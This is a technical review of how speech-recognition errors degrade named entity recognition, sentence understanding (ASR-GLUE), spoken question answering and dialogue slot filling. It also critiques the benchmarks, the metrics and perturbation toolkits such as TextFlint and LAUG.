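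Switchboard's labels are supposed to follow OntoNotes, but missing or different labels would explain its zero scores for ordinals and percentages much better than the way people talk on the telephone. Ordinals such as "first" and "second" are among the easiest entities to find, and the same tagger scored 0.79 on them in the earnings calls. Percentages score exactly zero on Switchboard, compared with 0.86 on OntoNotes.

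The overall scores may be too low. The study describes them as micro averages, which count every entity equally. But the unweighted averages of the 17 class scores it lists are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.35, almost the same as the reported 0.83, 0.51 and 0.37. If the reported figures are averages over classes, then languages and works of art count as much as people and dates, despite having only a few examples. Both score zero on Earnings-21, which would lower the overall score. People, organisations and dates score between 0.49 and 0.55 on Earnings-21, which is poor but well above 0.37.

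For entities with no recognition error, the error counts imply an F1 of about 0.72, nearly double the 0.37 on clean transcripts of the same calls. The two experiments therefore can't have used the same answer key and matching rule. According to the paper, the reference is the tagger's own output on the clean transcript, which might explain the difference. But some of the published examples look more like comparisons with human labels, so it isn't clear what the 51% measures.

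If the reference was human labels, the 51% includes every disagreement over labelling rules. If it was the tagger's own output, a difference between the two transcripts must have changed the tags. That difference could be a recognition error just outside the entity, like the "add" for "at" in the earlier restaurant request. Either way, it would be wrong to say that half of the errors are unrelated to speech recognition.

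*Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) corrected errors in the boundaries or type of about 8% of the entities in OntoNotes, the dataset this tagger was trained on.

The study doesn't include a tagger trained on the earnings calls' own labels, so we can't tell how much of the fall these differences explain. Taggers trained on matching material did much better on clean transcripts of speech. IdentiFinder reached 90.5 on news without capitals, and DeBERTa did as well as a second group of annotators on parliamentary speeches. Neither source is spontaneous conversation, so the pessimistic conclusion could still be right about casual talk. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a tagger trained on one collection can fail badly on another even when the transcript is perfect.

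### Two causes in one F1 score

The study's objection to F1 is more persuasive than its main result. When F1 is low on an ASR transcript, the score doesn't show whether the recogniser got names wrong, which calls for a better recogniser, or the tagger missed names that were transcribed correctly, which calls for a better tagger.

F1 also depends on entity boundaries, which are harder to decide in speech. Suppose the speaker says "John F. Kennedy", the recogniser writes "John eh Kennedy", and the tagger marks "John" and "Kennedy" as two people. A reader would still know who was meant, but under exact matching this is one missed entity and two false ones, so F1 is zero. If only the labels are compared, it is one correct person and one extra, so F1 is 0.67.

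Szymański and colleagues want a new metric that accounts for alignment, partial matches and both kinds of error. Reporting F1 on clean and ASR transcripts of the same speech, as Shon and colleagues did, is simpler and removes much of the confusion. Szymański and colleagues give F1 only for clean transcripts and raw counts only for ASR transcripts, so their study doesn't report a robustness gap for Earnings-21.

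Unlike the gap, their table of counts separates the effects of different recognition errors. Substitutions led mostly to omitted entities, while insertions led mostly to hallucinated ones. Developers would therefore tune the recogniser differently depending on whether their system must avoid missing names or inventing them.

### Arabic, and current recognisers

Taggers can still miss names in Arabic transcripts, even though Arabic script has no capital letters for a recogniser to drop. *CV-18 NER* (2026) added entity labels to Arabic recordings and tested five fine-tuned recognisers with four taggers based on BERT. The best pipeline, Whisper-medium followed by AraBERT, had an entity error rate of 51.3%. Pipelines built on another family of recognisers, AraBEST, had lower WER but made more entity errors. The French broadcasts described earlier showed the same pattern with much older models.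 The paper attributes part of the loss to similar-sounding words in Modern Standard Arabic, and finds that the best pipeline does well on common entities.

Current recognisers also fail on names in English. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) used Whisper to transcribe spoken questions for a system that searches a document collection in several steps before answering. Most of the failures came from corrupted names in the question. The system then searches for the wrong person or place, and a better tagger downstream can't help much. In the synthetic meetings of Porada and colleagues, errors were similarly concentrated on names, numbers and jargon.

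That concentration makes it risky to apply the old slope of 0.7 to a current recogniser. The slope, which predicts a loss of 3.5 points of F1 at a WER of 5%, comes from recognisers that got 13% to 28% of words wrong, including many ordinary words. If a modern system has eliminated the easy errors but still makes the errors on names, each remaining point of WER will lower F1 by more. The Vietnamese system is consistent with this. After allowing for formatting, it lost 12.2 points of F1 at a WER of 6.57%, or almost 1.9 points for each point of WER, although its strict scoring also contributed to the loss.

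Earnings calls would be good data for measuring this loss again. On Earnings-21, Microsoft's recogniser had a WER of 15.8% overall and 20.0% inside entities. Names of people, organisations and buildings had error rates of 30% to 50%. *Earnings25* (2026) provides 500 hours of newer calls, with baseline transcripts from Whisper and Nvidia's Parakeet.

### Redacting names from call transcripts

Call centres keep transcripts to check quality and train staff, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit what personal information they may hold. A tagger can find names, numbers and addresses so that software can replace each with a label such as "[NAME]", but any that the tagger misses stay in the transcript.

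Kaplan (2020), in *May I Ask Who's Calling?*, built a named entity tagger for a debt-collection call centre. The transcripts were in lower case, without digits or punctuation, and the annotators had no audio. When they read "I need oak leaves", they could not always tell whether the caller had said "Annie Oakley". Recognition errors also produced names that nobody had said. One speaker's "when did you want to process the refund" was transcribed as "brilliant and wendy jeff to process the refund", which seems to contain a full name.

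Redacting "wendy jeff" removes part of a harmless question, which is a nuisance to an analyst. Missing "I need oak leaves" also does little harm unless the company keeps the recording, because the transcribed words no longer identify anyone. The dangerous cases are names that the recogniser got right, or nearly right, but the tagger missed. Szymański and colleagues counted 3,607 missed entities whose words were all transcribed correctly. A redaction system would have left any personal details among them readable.

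Recall therefore matters more than F1 here. One version of Kaplan's tagger had a recall of 91.1% for names, 85.4% for numbers such as account numbers, and 75.0% for addresses. A recall of 91.1% sounds high, but a caller's name may come up several times. If it occurs three times and the tagger's misses are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is

1 − 0.911³ = 0.24,

or about one call in four. In practice the misses are probably related, because a tagger that fails on an unusual name once is likely to fail on it again. That would leave fewer calls with a leak, but more mentions of the name in each of them.

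The best version of the tagger had an average F1 of 97.7, but this is a poor guide to how much private information it would leave in transcripts. None of its listed entity types scored above 94.1, and email addresses scored only 50.0. The average is higher presumably because it also counts the ordinary words that the tagger correctly left untagged, which make up most of the transcript. The email scores are also hard to interpret. An earlier version scored zero on emails, often because its boundaries were off by a few words, which exact scoring counts as a complete miss. The privacy risk depends on which words were missed. Leaving in "dot com" doesn't identify the caller, but the part before "at" may be their full name.

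## What does the ASR-GLUE benchmark test, and what did it find?

ASR-GLUE tests whether a model can still judge the meaning of whole sentences after a speech recogniser has transcribed them. In the noisiest condition, BERT's scores fell by 11 to 32 points, depending on the task. The benchmark contains no intents, slots or entities, so these drops don't reliably predict how a booking system or a name tagger would perform.

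Feng and colleagues released ASR-GLUE in August 2021 and revised it in March 2022. Earlier speech tests covered specific tasks such as intent detection and slot filling, and the team wanted one for general language understanding. They took five tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of tests of written language understanding, and added a sixth, SciTail.

| Task | Source of the sentences | What the model decides |
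|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews | Whether a sentence is positive or negative |
| STS-B | News headlines, captions and other pairs | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 |
| QQP | Questions posted on Quora | Whether two questions mean the same thing |
| QNLI | A reading-comprehension dataset | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question |
| RTE | A series of annual research contests | Whether one text follows from another |
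| SciTail | Science | Whether a premise supports a hypothesis |

### Making the recordings

The training data remained clean written text. For testing, Feng and colleagues picked sentences at random from each task, excluding those longer than 100 words or containing abbreviations, sums of money, addresses or unusual names. Six native speakers from the US, three men and three women aged 18 to 40, each read every sentence aloud in quiet surroundings. They imagined they were talking to someone, and could make small changes such as saying "can't" for "cannot".

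Software then made two degraded copies of each recording. The original is labeled "low noise". The "medium noise" copy adds reverberation, the echo of a voice in a room, and background noise at an SNR of 15 dB, so the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. The "high noise" copy adds reverberation and background noise at 10 dB, so the speech has 10 times the power of the noise. The team used 843 background noises, including ringing phones and passing vehicles, and 417 simulated room echoes.

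Finally, a recogniser built with the open-source Kaldi toolkit and trained on 6,000 hours of speech transcribed all the recordings. Its WER ranged from 12.49% on STS-B at low noise to 47.03% on RTE at high noise. These rates may be off by a few points. All six speakers read the same SST-2 sentences, so the average of their separate rates should be about the same as the rate for the whole task, but at low noise the average is 22.1% and the published rate for the task is 18.35%.

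Echo probably caused more of the errors than noise did. The WER rose by 11 to 15 points from the low to the medium setting, which adds both echo and noise, but by only 3 to 8 points from medium to high, which just makes the noise louder. *Oído* (2026), which describes a recogniser that runs on a $5 chip, tested echo and noise separately on read audiobooks. A small Kaldi recogniser had a WER of 9.1% on the clean recordings, 10.7% with kitchen noise at 10 dB, and 33.6% with strong reverberation and no noise. ASR-GLUE's "high noise" setting is therefore closer to someone speaking across an echoing room than to someone talking into a phone on a busy street.

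### How far the scores fell

The team fine-tuned BERT on the clean training data for each task and tested it on the transcripts. The table gives accuracy, except for STS-B, where the score is the rank correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how well people did when listening to the high-noise recordings.

| Task | WER, low to high noise | BERT, clean text | BERT, low | BERT, medium | BERT, high | People, high |
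|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18–35% | 92.3 | 88.6 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| STS-B | 12–29% | 91.1 | 85.4 | 69.9 | 63.9 | 85.4 |
| QQP | 14–27% | 87.2 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| QNLI | 23–38% | 90.7 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| RTE | 25–47% | 68.9 | 60.1 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 63.1 |
| SciTail | 18–34% | 94.7 | 75.3 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 90.1 |

BERT's score falls on every task each time the noise level rises, but WER is a poor predictor of how far it falls. At low noise, SST-2 and SciTail had almost the same WER, yet BERT's score dropped by less than 4 points on SST-2 and by 19 points on SciTail.

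BERT's score fell least on SST-2, the only task with a single sentence to judge. A film review often has several words that point the same way, so its sentiment can still be clear when one is lost, much as an intent can. The other five tasks compare two texts. If both contain the same technical term and the recogniser gets it wrong in only one, the texts no longer seem to match. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. RTE may seem less affected by recognition errors than it is, because it has two possible answers and BERT's 52.9% is little better than guessing, so the score could hardly fall further.

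Missing punctuation may also account for some of the drop in performance, since recognisers often omit it. The team did not test BERT on clean text with the punctuation removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Feng and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, three encoder models from the same period as BERT. All of them lost accuracy as the noise increased. But the team compared them only on SST-2, where BERT had lost the least accuracy, so the results give little evidence about which model would do best on the harder tasks.

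### Which errors mattered

The analysis of error types also used only SST-2. Similar-sounding words, already the most common kind of error, became more common as noise increased, and so did deletions. Insertions and merged words stayed at about the same level.

The team grouped the transcripts by error type and compared BERT's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on the clean versions of the same sentences. Merged words did the least harm. This makes sense for film reviews, because merging often affects small words that carry no opinion. When "the drain is clogged" becomes "the drains clogged", the meaning barely changes. Merging can do more harm in slot filling. In a restaurant booking, for example, turning "for three people" into "free people" removes the party size.

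*Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) later found more generally that models can tolerate a certain amount of noise and that the type of error matters.

### The gap between speakers

The recogniser made many more errors on some speakers than on others. On SST-2 at low noise, its WER was 11.5% for speaker 1 and 38.4% for speaker 6, who had a strong regional accent. On STS-B and QNLI, however, speaker 3 had a higher WER than speaker 6.

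Feng and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 27 to 32 points higher for speaker 1 than for speaker 6. They probably reported a difference in WER as accuracy by mistake, since the two speakers' WERs differed by 26.9 points at low noise and 31.6 at medium noise.

The accuracy figure is also hard to reconcile with BERT's average. At low noise, BERT scored 88.6% across all six speakers. Suppose it did as well on speaker 1 as on clean text, 92.3%, and 27 points worse on speaker 6, 65.3%. The other four speakers would then have to average

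(6 × 88.6 − 92.3 − 65.3) / 4 = 93.5%,

which is higher than the score on clean text, even though the recogniser got between 14% and 30% of those speakers' words wrong. BERT did do worse on speakers with a higher WER, but the true gap in accuracy was almost certainly much smaller than 27 points.

### A test of 155 sentences

ASR-GLUE looks larger than it is. It lists 2,790 test items for SST-2, but this count appears to include every recording of every sentence. Six speakers at three noise levels make 18 recordings per sentence, and 2,790 / 18 is exactly 155. The counts for the other tasks also divide evenly by 18:

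| Task | Listed test items | Implied distinct items |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2,790 | 155 |
| STS-B | 3,222 | 179 |
| QQP | 3,996 | 222 |
| QNLI | 2,718 | 151 |
| RTE | 2,088 | 116 |
| SciTail | 2,736 | 152 |

The smaller numbers are inferred, since Feng and colleagues do not state them, but a result from another paper supports them. *How ChatGPT is Robust for Spoken Language Understanding?* (Li, Chen and Yu) reports that ChatGPT's accuracy on the clean SST-2 sentences was 85.16%, which matches 132 out of 155.

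With so few sentences, luck in choosing them affects the scores. The usual estimate of this sampling error for an accuracy p on n independent items is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

BERT's accuracy on SST-2 at high noise is 80.8% over 155 sentences, so the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, from roughly 75% to 87%. The 930 high-noise recordings aren't independent, because a sentence with an ambiguous opinion is difficult whoever reads it. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of only 1.3 points. The true standard error is somewhere between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

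BERT's 11-point drop on SST-2 is too large to be luck, particularly as the clean and noisy scores come from the same sentences. Small differences between models could be luck, because each sentence is worth 0.65 points on clean text and a 1.3-point lead means only two more correct answers. RTE is even less precise, with a standard error of 4.3 points on its clean score.

More recordings of the same sentences would not solve this. The benchmark also has too few speakers, since six people cannot represent the accents of the US, let alone those of other English-speaking countries.

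### People heard the audio, BERT read the transcript

Feng and colleagues conclude that models are far less robust than people. People's scores fell by 1 to 6 points when the noise went from low to high, while BERT's fell by 6 to 22. On SciTail, for example, people scored 90.8% at low noise and 90.1% at high noise.

The comparison isn't fair to BERT, because the people listened to the recordings while BERT received only transcripts. Someone who hears "the man couldn't lift his son" through an echo may hear it correctly, but BERT received "the man couldn't lived his son". The gap between people and BERT therefore combines better hearing with better understanding of damaged text. The team could have separated the two by asking people to read the same transcripts, but did not do this.

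Recognisers from ASR-GLUE's period made more errors than people on noisy speech. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed English speech with background noise at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB, with a WER of about 14%. Two older recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, had WERs of about 42% and 30% on the same recordings. Better hearing could therefore explain a good part of the human advantage in ASR-GLUE. It would not explain an advantage over the best current recognisers, because Parakeet and a large version of Whisper had WERs of only 5% to 6%, lower than the human listeners.

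On all six tasks, BERT scored 2 to 4 points higher on clean text than people did when listening to the low-noise recordings, so the human scores are not an upper limit on understanding either. BERT had learned from thousands of labelled examples how each dataset's annotators tended to decide, whereas the listeners had a short training session and an exam.

### The missing names and numbers

No ASR-GLUE task requires a model to return a value from the sentence, such as a city name. If a reviewer says "the best film I've seen in Leicester" and the recogniser writes "lester", the opinion is still positive, and a model can classify it correctly without identifying the city. A model can therefore do well on ASR-GLUE and still fail completely at booking a table, which depends on extracting such values.

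Leaving out unusual names, addresses, abbreviations and currency expressions makes the benchmark even less informative about entities. The reason may have been practical, because people can read "$5m" or an abbreviation aloud in several ways and a scorer would have to accept them all. But these words matter most for named entity recognition, and speech recognisers get them wrong most often. Excluding them also makes the speech recognition part of the test easier than it would be on an unfiltered sample of the same text.

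The sentences also come from written text. Questions from Quora resemble what people ask a voice assistant, but few people speak like a news headline. ASR-GLUE is more realistic than a test with synthetic voices because people with different accents recorded it, but it doesn't cover hesitations, restarts or conversation.

### Two tests of question answering

Two other benchmarks test question answering using SQuAD, a large set of questions whose answers are stretches of text from Wikipedia articles. One introduces errors into the articles and the other into the questions.

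*Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used a synthetic voice to read the articles aloud and an open-source recogniser to transcribe the audio, with a WER of 22.7%. The questions stayed as clean text. Five pre-BERT models averaged an F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, of 74.5 on the original articles and 55.4 on the transcripts. In one example, the recogniser turned "area" into "harry". A model was then asked who considered Los Angeles County a separate area, and it returned a phrase ending in "harry", apparently because the question called for a person. The correct answer was the United States Census Bureau.

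The full loss is greater than 19 points, because the team removed every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript. That left 5,351 test questions, about half of the original set. Many of the removed answers were probably names.

The team also proposed a score that does not depend on spelling. It compares when the model's chosen words occur in the audio with when the speaker gave the answer, and divides the overlap by the total time the two cover. If the answer runs from 10 to 12 seconds and the model picks 11 to 13, they share one second out of three, so the score is 0.33. The score suits a system that plays back the relevant part of a recording. Like other methods that locate words by time, it gives credit for finding a misspelled name.

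*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) kept the articles clean and used spoken questions, which is closer to how people use a voice assistant. A synthetic voice and three human speakers read the 1,190 questions, and Google's recogniser transcribed them.

| Questions | WER | BERT F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0% | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Synthetic voice | 17% | 77.0 | 81.4 |
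| Human speakers | 31% | 67.1 | 73.6 |

BERT and RoBERTa are level on clean text, but RoBERTa scores 6.5 points higher on the human recordings. RoBERTa also scores higher on the synthetic voice, but testing with that voice understates the loss from speech. BERT loses 7.6 points on it, compared with 17.5 on the human recordings.

NoiseQA also includes the punctuation test that ASR-GLUE lacks. Removing only the punctuation from the clean questions lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points. Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly from text but not from speech. In 14% of these, the transcript differed from the original only in punctuation, and in another 28% it had become meaningless. The recogniser had introduced a name in 12% and lost one in 10%, errors that ASR-GLUE's selection of sentences makes less likely.

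### Error rates since 2021

ASR-GLUE's scores describe BERT reading the output of a Kaldi recogniser in 2021. Even then, a better recogniser would have given a different picture. Feng and colleagues repeated the STS-B test with Google's service on the same recordings:

| Recogniser | Clean text | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi | 91.1 | 85.4 | 69.9 | 63.9 |
| Google | 91.1 | 87.0 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

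At high noise, switching to Google's recogniser reduced BERT's loss from 27 points to 9. The switch nearly eliminated the loss for speaker 1, but BERT still lost about 15 points on speaker 6. Feng and colleagues took this as evidence that understanding models must become more robust however good recognisers get. The difference between speakers is equally an argument for recognisers that handle more accents, and two speakers are too few to show which would help more.

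A follow-up paper, *ASR-Robust Natural Language Understanding on ASR-GLUE dataset* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2022), focuses on making the understanding models more robust.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since ASR-GLUE. In *Oído*'s test with reverberation and kitchen noise at 10 dB, which resembles ASR-GLUE's high-noise condition, the small Kaldi recogniser had a WER of 30.4%, the smallest Whisper model had 19.8%, and the best of the models built for the $5 chip had 10.4%. That last figure is lower than ASR-GLUE's WER on any task at low noise, although audiobooks are easier to transcribe than some of ASR-GLUE's sentences. Larger systems do better. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers on recordings that include meetings, earnings calls and audiobooks. By March 2026, the best had an average WER of 5.42% in English.

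If someone transcribed ASR-GLUE's recordings again with a current recogniser, BERT's high-noise scores would probably be closer to its old low-noise scores. Tests that reuse the published transcripts measure how well a model copes with an outdated recogniser's mistakes. They can still show whether one language model handles recognition errors better than another, but they will exaggerate how much accuracy a new voice product would lose.

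High error rates still occur, though. The best of *Oído*'s chip models got 24.7% of the words wrong with four other people talking in the background at an SNR of 5 dB. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems and found error rates of only 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech, but four of the systems left out 26% to 32% of the words when people whispered. In one of them, most of the missing words never reached the recogniser because separate software failed to detect the speech. Relaxing that software's settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

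## Can text-perturbation toolkits such as TextFlint stand in for speech errors?

Text-perturbation toolkits edit written test sentences by rule. They can show that a model depends on familiar names, capitals or punctuation, which speech recognition also disturbs, but their scores poorly predict how much worse the model will perform on speech. Converting the text to synthetic speech and transcribing it with a recogniser produces more realistic errors, though usually fewer than human speech does.

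### How a toolkit alters a test set

A toolkit changes each sentence in a labelled test set and updates the labels to make a new test set. A developer then scores the same model on both. Nobody has to record or label anything new, so one test set can yield dozens of altered ones.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit of this kind from Fudan University. It has 20 general transformations, such as adding typos or removing punctuation, and 60 task-specific ones, covering 12 tasks in all. The team used it to turn 24 datasets into 6,903 altered ones and tested 95 models on them. TextFlint can also use a particular model's scores to search for edits that cause that model to make errors. The ordinary transformations don't depend on the model, so every model receives the same altered text.

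For entity recognition, TextFlint stores each sentence as a list of words with BIO tags. To replace a name, it removes the name's words and tags, inserts the new name, and gives it the old label.

### Five tests of entity recognition

Gui and colleagues ran five tests on ten taggers dating from 2016 to 2019, including two versions of BERT. The text came from CoNLL 2003, a set of news articles with labels for people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names. The table gives the ten taggers' average F1, and the last column gives the lowest and highest F1 on the altered text.

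| Test | Change to the text | F1 before | F1 after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined sentences | Several sentences become one | 91.07 | 89.45 | 86.9–90.7 |
| Entity typos | Each name gets a typo | 91.81 | 82.69 | 74.3–86.8 |
| Longer names | A long name replaces each name | 91.06 | 65.10 | 51.1–79.3 |
| Unseen entities | An unfamiliar name replaces each name | 91.06 | 64.32 | 43.6–73.5 |
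| Another category | A name from another category replaces each name | 91.06 | 44.28 | 41.3–47.2 |

The scores before the change differ slightly, probably because the toolkit leaves out sentences that a transformation cannot alter.

Typos lower the score by only 9 points even though they affect nearly every name. TextFlint makes one random edit to one word of each name and by default leaves the first letter unchanged. For example, "Shanghai" might become "Shenghai", which keeps the capital letter and most of the spelling.

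The paper describes the longer-names test as spelling out acronyms, so that "NLP" becomes "Natural Language Processing". TextFlint's code instead replaces a name with a long one picked at random from a list for the same entity type, whether or not the original was an acronym. This test, the unseen-entity test and the cross-category test change only the names of people, organisations and places, and leave miscellaneous names as they were.

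Which tagger is most robust depends on the test. The version of BERT that distinguishes capitals scored 79.3 on longer names, more than 11 points above any tagger not based on BERT. On unseen names it came fourth with 68.7, behind Flair at 73.5. Flair builds its word vectors from characters, which may help with unseen names. Because a model that is robust to one change in the text can be fragile to another, a good score on any one of these tests is weak evidence of how it will handle speech errors.

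### Is the cross-category test fair?

Gui and colleagues say that BERT lost more than half of its accuracy on several tasks, including entity recognition. On CoNLL 2003, BERT's score fell that much only on the cross-category test, from 91.4 to 44.4. The next largest drop, on unseen names, was a quarter of its score. The claim about entity recognition therefore depends heavily on whether the cross-category test is labeled correctly.

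The answer key keeps the label of the name that was removed. In the paper's example, "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai", and a tagger that correctly marks Shanghai as a place is scored as wrong against the label for "NLP".

The old label is sometimes still correct when a place name replaces an organisation's name. In a football report, "Shanghai beat Milan" refers to two teams, so both names should be labelled as organisations. The test would be fair if every name were ambiguous and the rest of the sentence made its type clear, but the code picks names regardless of the sentence, and the paper describes them only as coming from a different category.

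The results also suggest a problem with the answer key. All ten taggers score within 6 points of each other on this test, whereas the best beats the worst by 28 to 30 points on the other two tests that replace names. If the test measured skill, the better taggers should have done better. More likely, they all labelled many of the new names correctly and lost marks for it.

To check the quality of their altered text, Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task. Cross-category sentences scored 3.44 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 3.48 for the originals. However, the raters judged only whether the text was natural and grammatical, so a sentence like "I love Shanghai" could score well even if its label was wrong.

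### Typing and scanning errors

Several of TextFlint's general transformations misspell words, but none of these imitates a speech recogniser's errors. One inserts common misspellings, such as "difinately". Another replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, turning "word" into "worf", and a third imitates scanning software that misreads "like" as "l1ke".

Typos damage a word's spelling but usually leave enough of it to identify the word. When a speech recogniser makes an error, it tends to output correctly spelled words that no longer identify the original. For example, if it turns "Leicester" into "less time", the city's name is lost. A recogniser can also merge, split or drop words, whereas a typo stays within one word.

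Some evidence suggests that the source of the errors matters little. The performance of Miller and colleagues' 1990s tagger, described earlier, fell about as much with scanning errors as with speech errors. But that tagger was simple and was tested on real scans. Random character edits may affect an encoder model differently, because it can often use the surviving fragments of a misspelled word.

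TextFlint does not appear to have gained a speech test since. Its documentation groups the transformations by task and has no group for speech, and the paper describes no homophone swap for Chinese. The code had last changed in September 2022 when Ecosyste.ms checked it in March 2025, according to the site's catalogue entry, *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*.

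A different toolkit, TextAttack, can replace Chinese characters with homophones. This is closer to a recogniser's mistakes than a typo is, because it produces real characters that sound right. It would still miss near-homophones, as in the example from Zhou and colleagues, where *beijing* ("Beijing") became *beiji* ("north pole"). A one-for-one swap also cannot drop a word or run two together.

### LAUG's synthetic voice

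LAUG, the toolkit that Liu and colleagues built to test dialogue systems, simulates speech by converting each user utterance to audio with gTTS, a text-to-speech tool, and transcribing the audio with DeepSpeech2, a recogniser trained on English recordings from Baidu. The resulting errors depend on how words sound and on which words the recogniser scores as likely, as they would with a human speaker.

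LAUG also has three tests that use text alone. Word perturbation inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces words, and sometimes replaces a slot value with a new one. Paraphrasing uses a language model to rewrite the request. The disfluency test adds hesitations and self-corrections, such as "Liverpool, sorry, I mean Cambridge". Running all four tests on the same data allows speech errors to be compared with other changes. The table shows how much each test altered MultiWOZ and gives the F1 of two models trained on the original text to return the domain, intent, slot and value.

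| Test | Words changed | Slot values changed | BERT F1 | CopyNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 0% | 93.40 | 90.97 |
| Word perturbation | 16.0% | 36.3% | 90.96 | 85.25 |
| Paraphrasing | 74.4% | 13.3% | 88.51 | 87.40 |
| Simulated speech errors | 14.5% | 40.8% | 82.35 | 71.06 |
| Disfluency | 30.4% | 0.4% | 85.98 | 77.66 |

Word perturbation and the speech simulation change similar numbers of words and slot values, but BERT loses 2.4 points under word perturbation and 11.1 under the simulation because they change the values in different ways. Word perturbation replaces "Cambridge" with another real place, such as "Liverpool", in its normal spelling. The simulation can produce a string that doesn't look like a place, or write a time as "thirteen forty five" when the training data always has "13:45".

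Part of BERT's loss may therefore come from the format of the times, not from recognition errors.

The disfluency test separates the effects of self-corrections and repeated words, which are mixed together in corpora of spoken dialogue. Removing self-corrections raises BERT's score on the test from 86.0 to 91.1, so they cause about two thirds of the loss from disfluencies. Repeated words barely lower the score. The speech simulation contains no disfluencies because a synthetic voice reads the text exactly as written.

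### An answer key that follows the mistake

LAUG searches the recogniser's transcript for each slot value using fuzzy matching, which accepts a string that is similar enough to the original value. If it finds "lester" where the text had "leicester", it changes the value in the answer key to "lester". If nothing is similar enough, it deletes the value and its label from the answer key.

This scores the model against what was transcribed, which hides the harm to the user. Suppose a user asks for a train from Leicester to Cambridge arriving by 13:45. The recogniser writes "lester" for the first city, makes the second unrecognisable, and gets the time right. A model then returns "lester" as the departure point, the correct time, and no destination.

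| What was said | Model's output | LAUG's key | Scored by LAUG | Scored against what was said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from: leicester | lester | lester | Correct | Wrong |
| to: cambridge | nothing | (deleted) | Not counted | Missed |
| arrive: 13:45 | 13:45 | 13:45 | Correct | Correct |

This output has an F1 of 1.00 against LAUG's key, but against what the user said, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.40. The deletion rule is the more worrying of the two because it removes the most badly damaged values from the test. It can also lower a good model's score by counting a false slot when the model works out from the earlier conversation that the user was going to Cambridge.

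Human annotators approved 95.1% of LAUG's simulated utterances and 96.7% of the labels, but these checks do not address this issue. For speech, the annotators judged whether the new words sounded like the old ones, and "Lester" easily meets that criterion.

*Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of simulation but kept the original answers. It tested separate encoder models for intents and slots on MASSIVE, a written collection of assistant commands based on SLURP. Intent accuracy fell by 4 or 5 points, depending on the synthetic voice. Slot F1 fell by 19 points with both voices, from 0.80 to 0.61. LAUG's losses combine intents and slots, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one would expect a slot loss of this size if LAUG's answer key hides part of the damage.

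Kubis and colleagues also object to measuring robustness by subtraction alone. Up to 10% of the changed outputs went from wrong to right, which offsets some of the new errors. Up to 30% went from one wrong answer to another, which subtraction doesn't count. A later part of the system may respond differently to the two wrong answers, so a developer might want to count those changes too.

### Retraining on simulated errors

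Liu and colleagues also added altered sentences to the training data, drawn equally from the four tests. The table shows how this affected performance on simulated speech errors in MultiWOZ. The last column gives the share of the original loss that retraining recovered.

| Model | Clean text | Speech errors | Speech errors, after retraining | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 77.98 | 86.97 | 67% |
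| BERT | 93.40 | 82.35 | 89.86 | 68% |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 81.16 | 90.06 | 73% |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 71.06 | 85.69 | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 80.74 | 86.55 | 54% |

Scores on clean text changed by less than half a point. On Frames, which has about an eighth as many training dialogues, the gains were smaller, and BERT recovered only 1.7 of the 8.5 points it had lost.

These gains are partly due to the answer key, which only requires a model to learn that "lester" can fill a city slot, not that it means Leicester. The model can also learn to accept times written as words. Both skills are useful, but a booking service would still have to work out which city the user wanted.

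The retraining experiment also gives the most direct evidence on whether text edits can replace speech errors. Extra training on swapped words, paraphrases and hesitations alone did little to prepare either model for recognition errors. It raised BERT's score on the speech test only from 82.4 to 83.5, and MILU's score did not improve. When the extra training data also included the speech part, BERT scored 89.9.

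Simulated speech errors can fail in the same way if they don't resemble real ones. *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020), a study of chatbots, compared simulated errors with those in transcripts of real audio. Only about 10% of the real substitutions also appeared in the simulated data, which had too many insertions and deletions. Training on simulated errors improved results reasonably well when the test errors were of the same kind, but very little otherwise.

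### LAUG's test with real users

To test whether the simulation reflected real use, Liu and colleagues chose 120 combinations of intents and slots from MultiWOZ. Users recorded two differently worded requests for each combination on their own computers, with the usual background noise. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the 240 recordings, and people checked the labels.

| Model and training | Clean text | Simulated speech errors | Real users |
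|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original data | 93.40 | 82.35 | 65.22 |
| BERT, with altered data | 93.32 | 89.86 | 69.12 |
| MILU, original data | 91.33 | 77.98 | 63.55 |
| MILU, with altered data | 91.39 | 86.97 | 66.77 |

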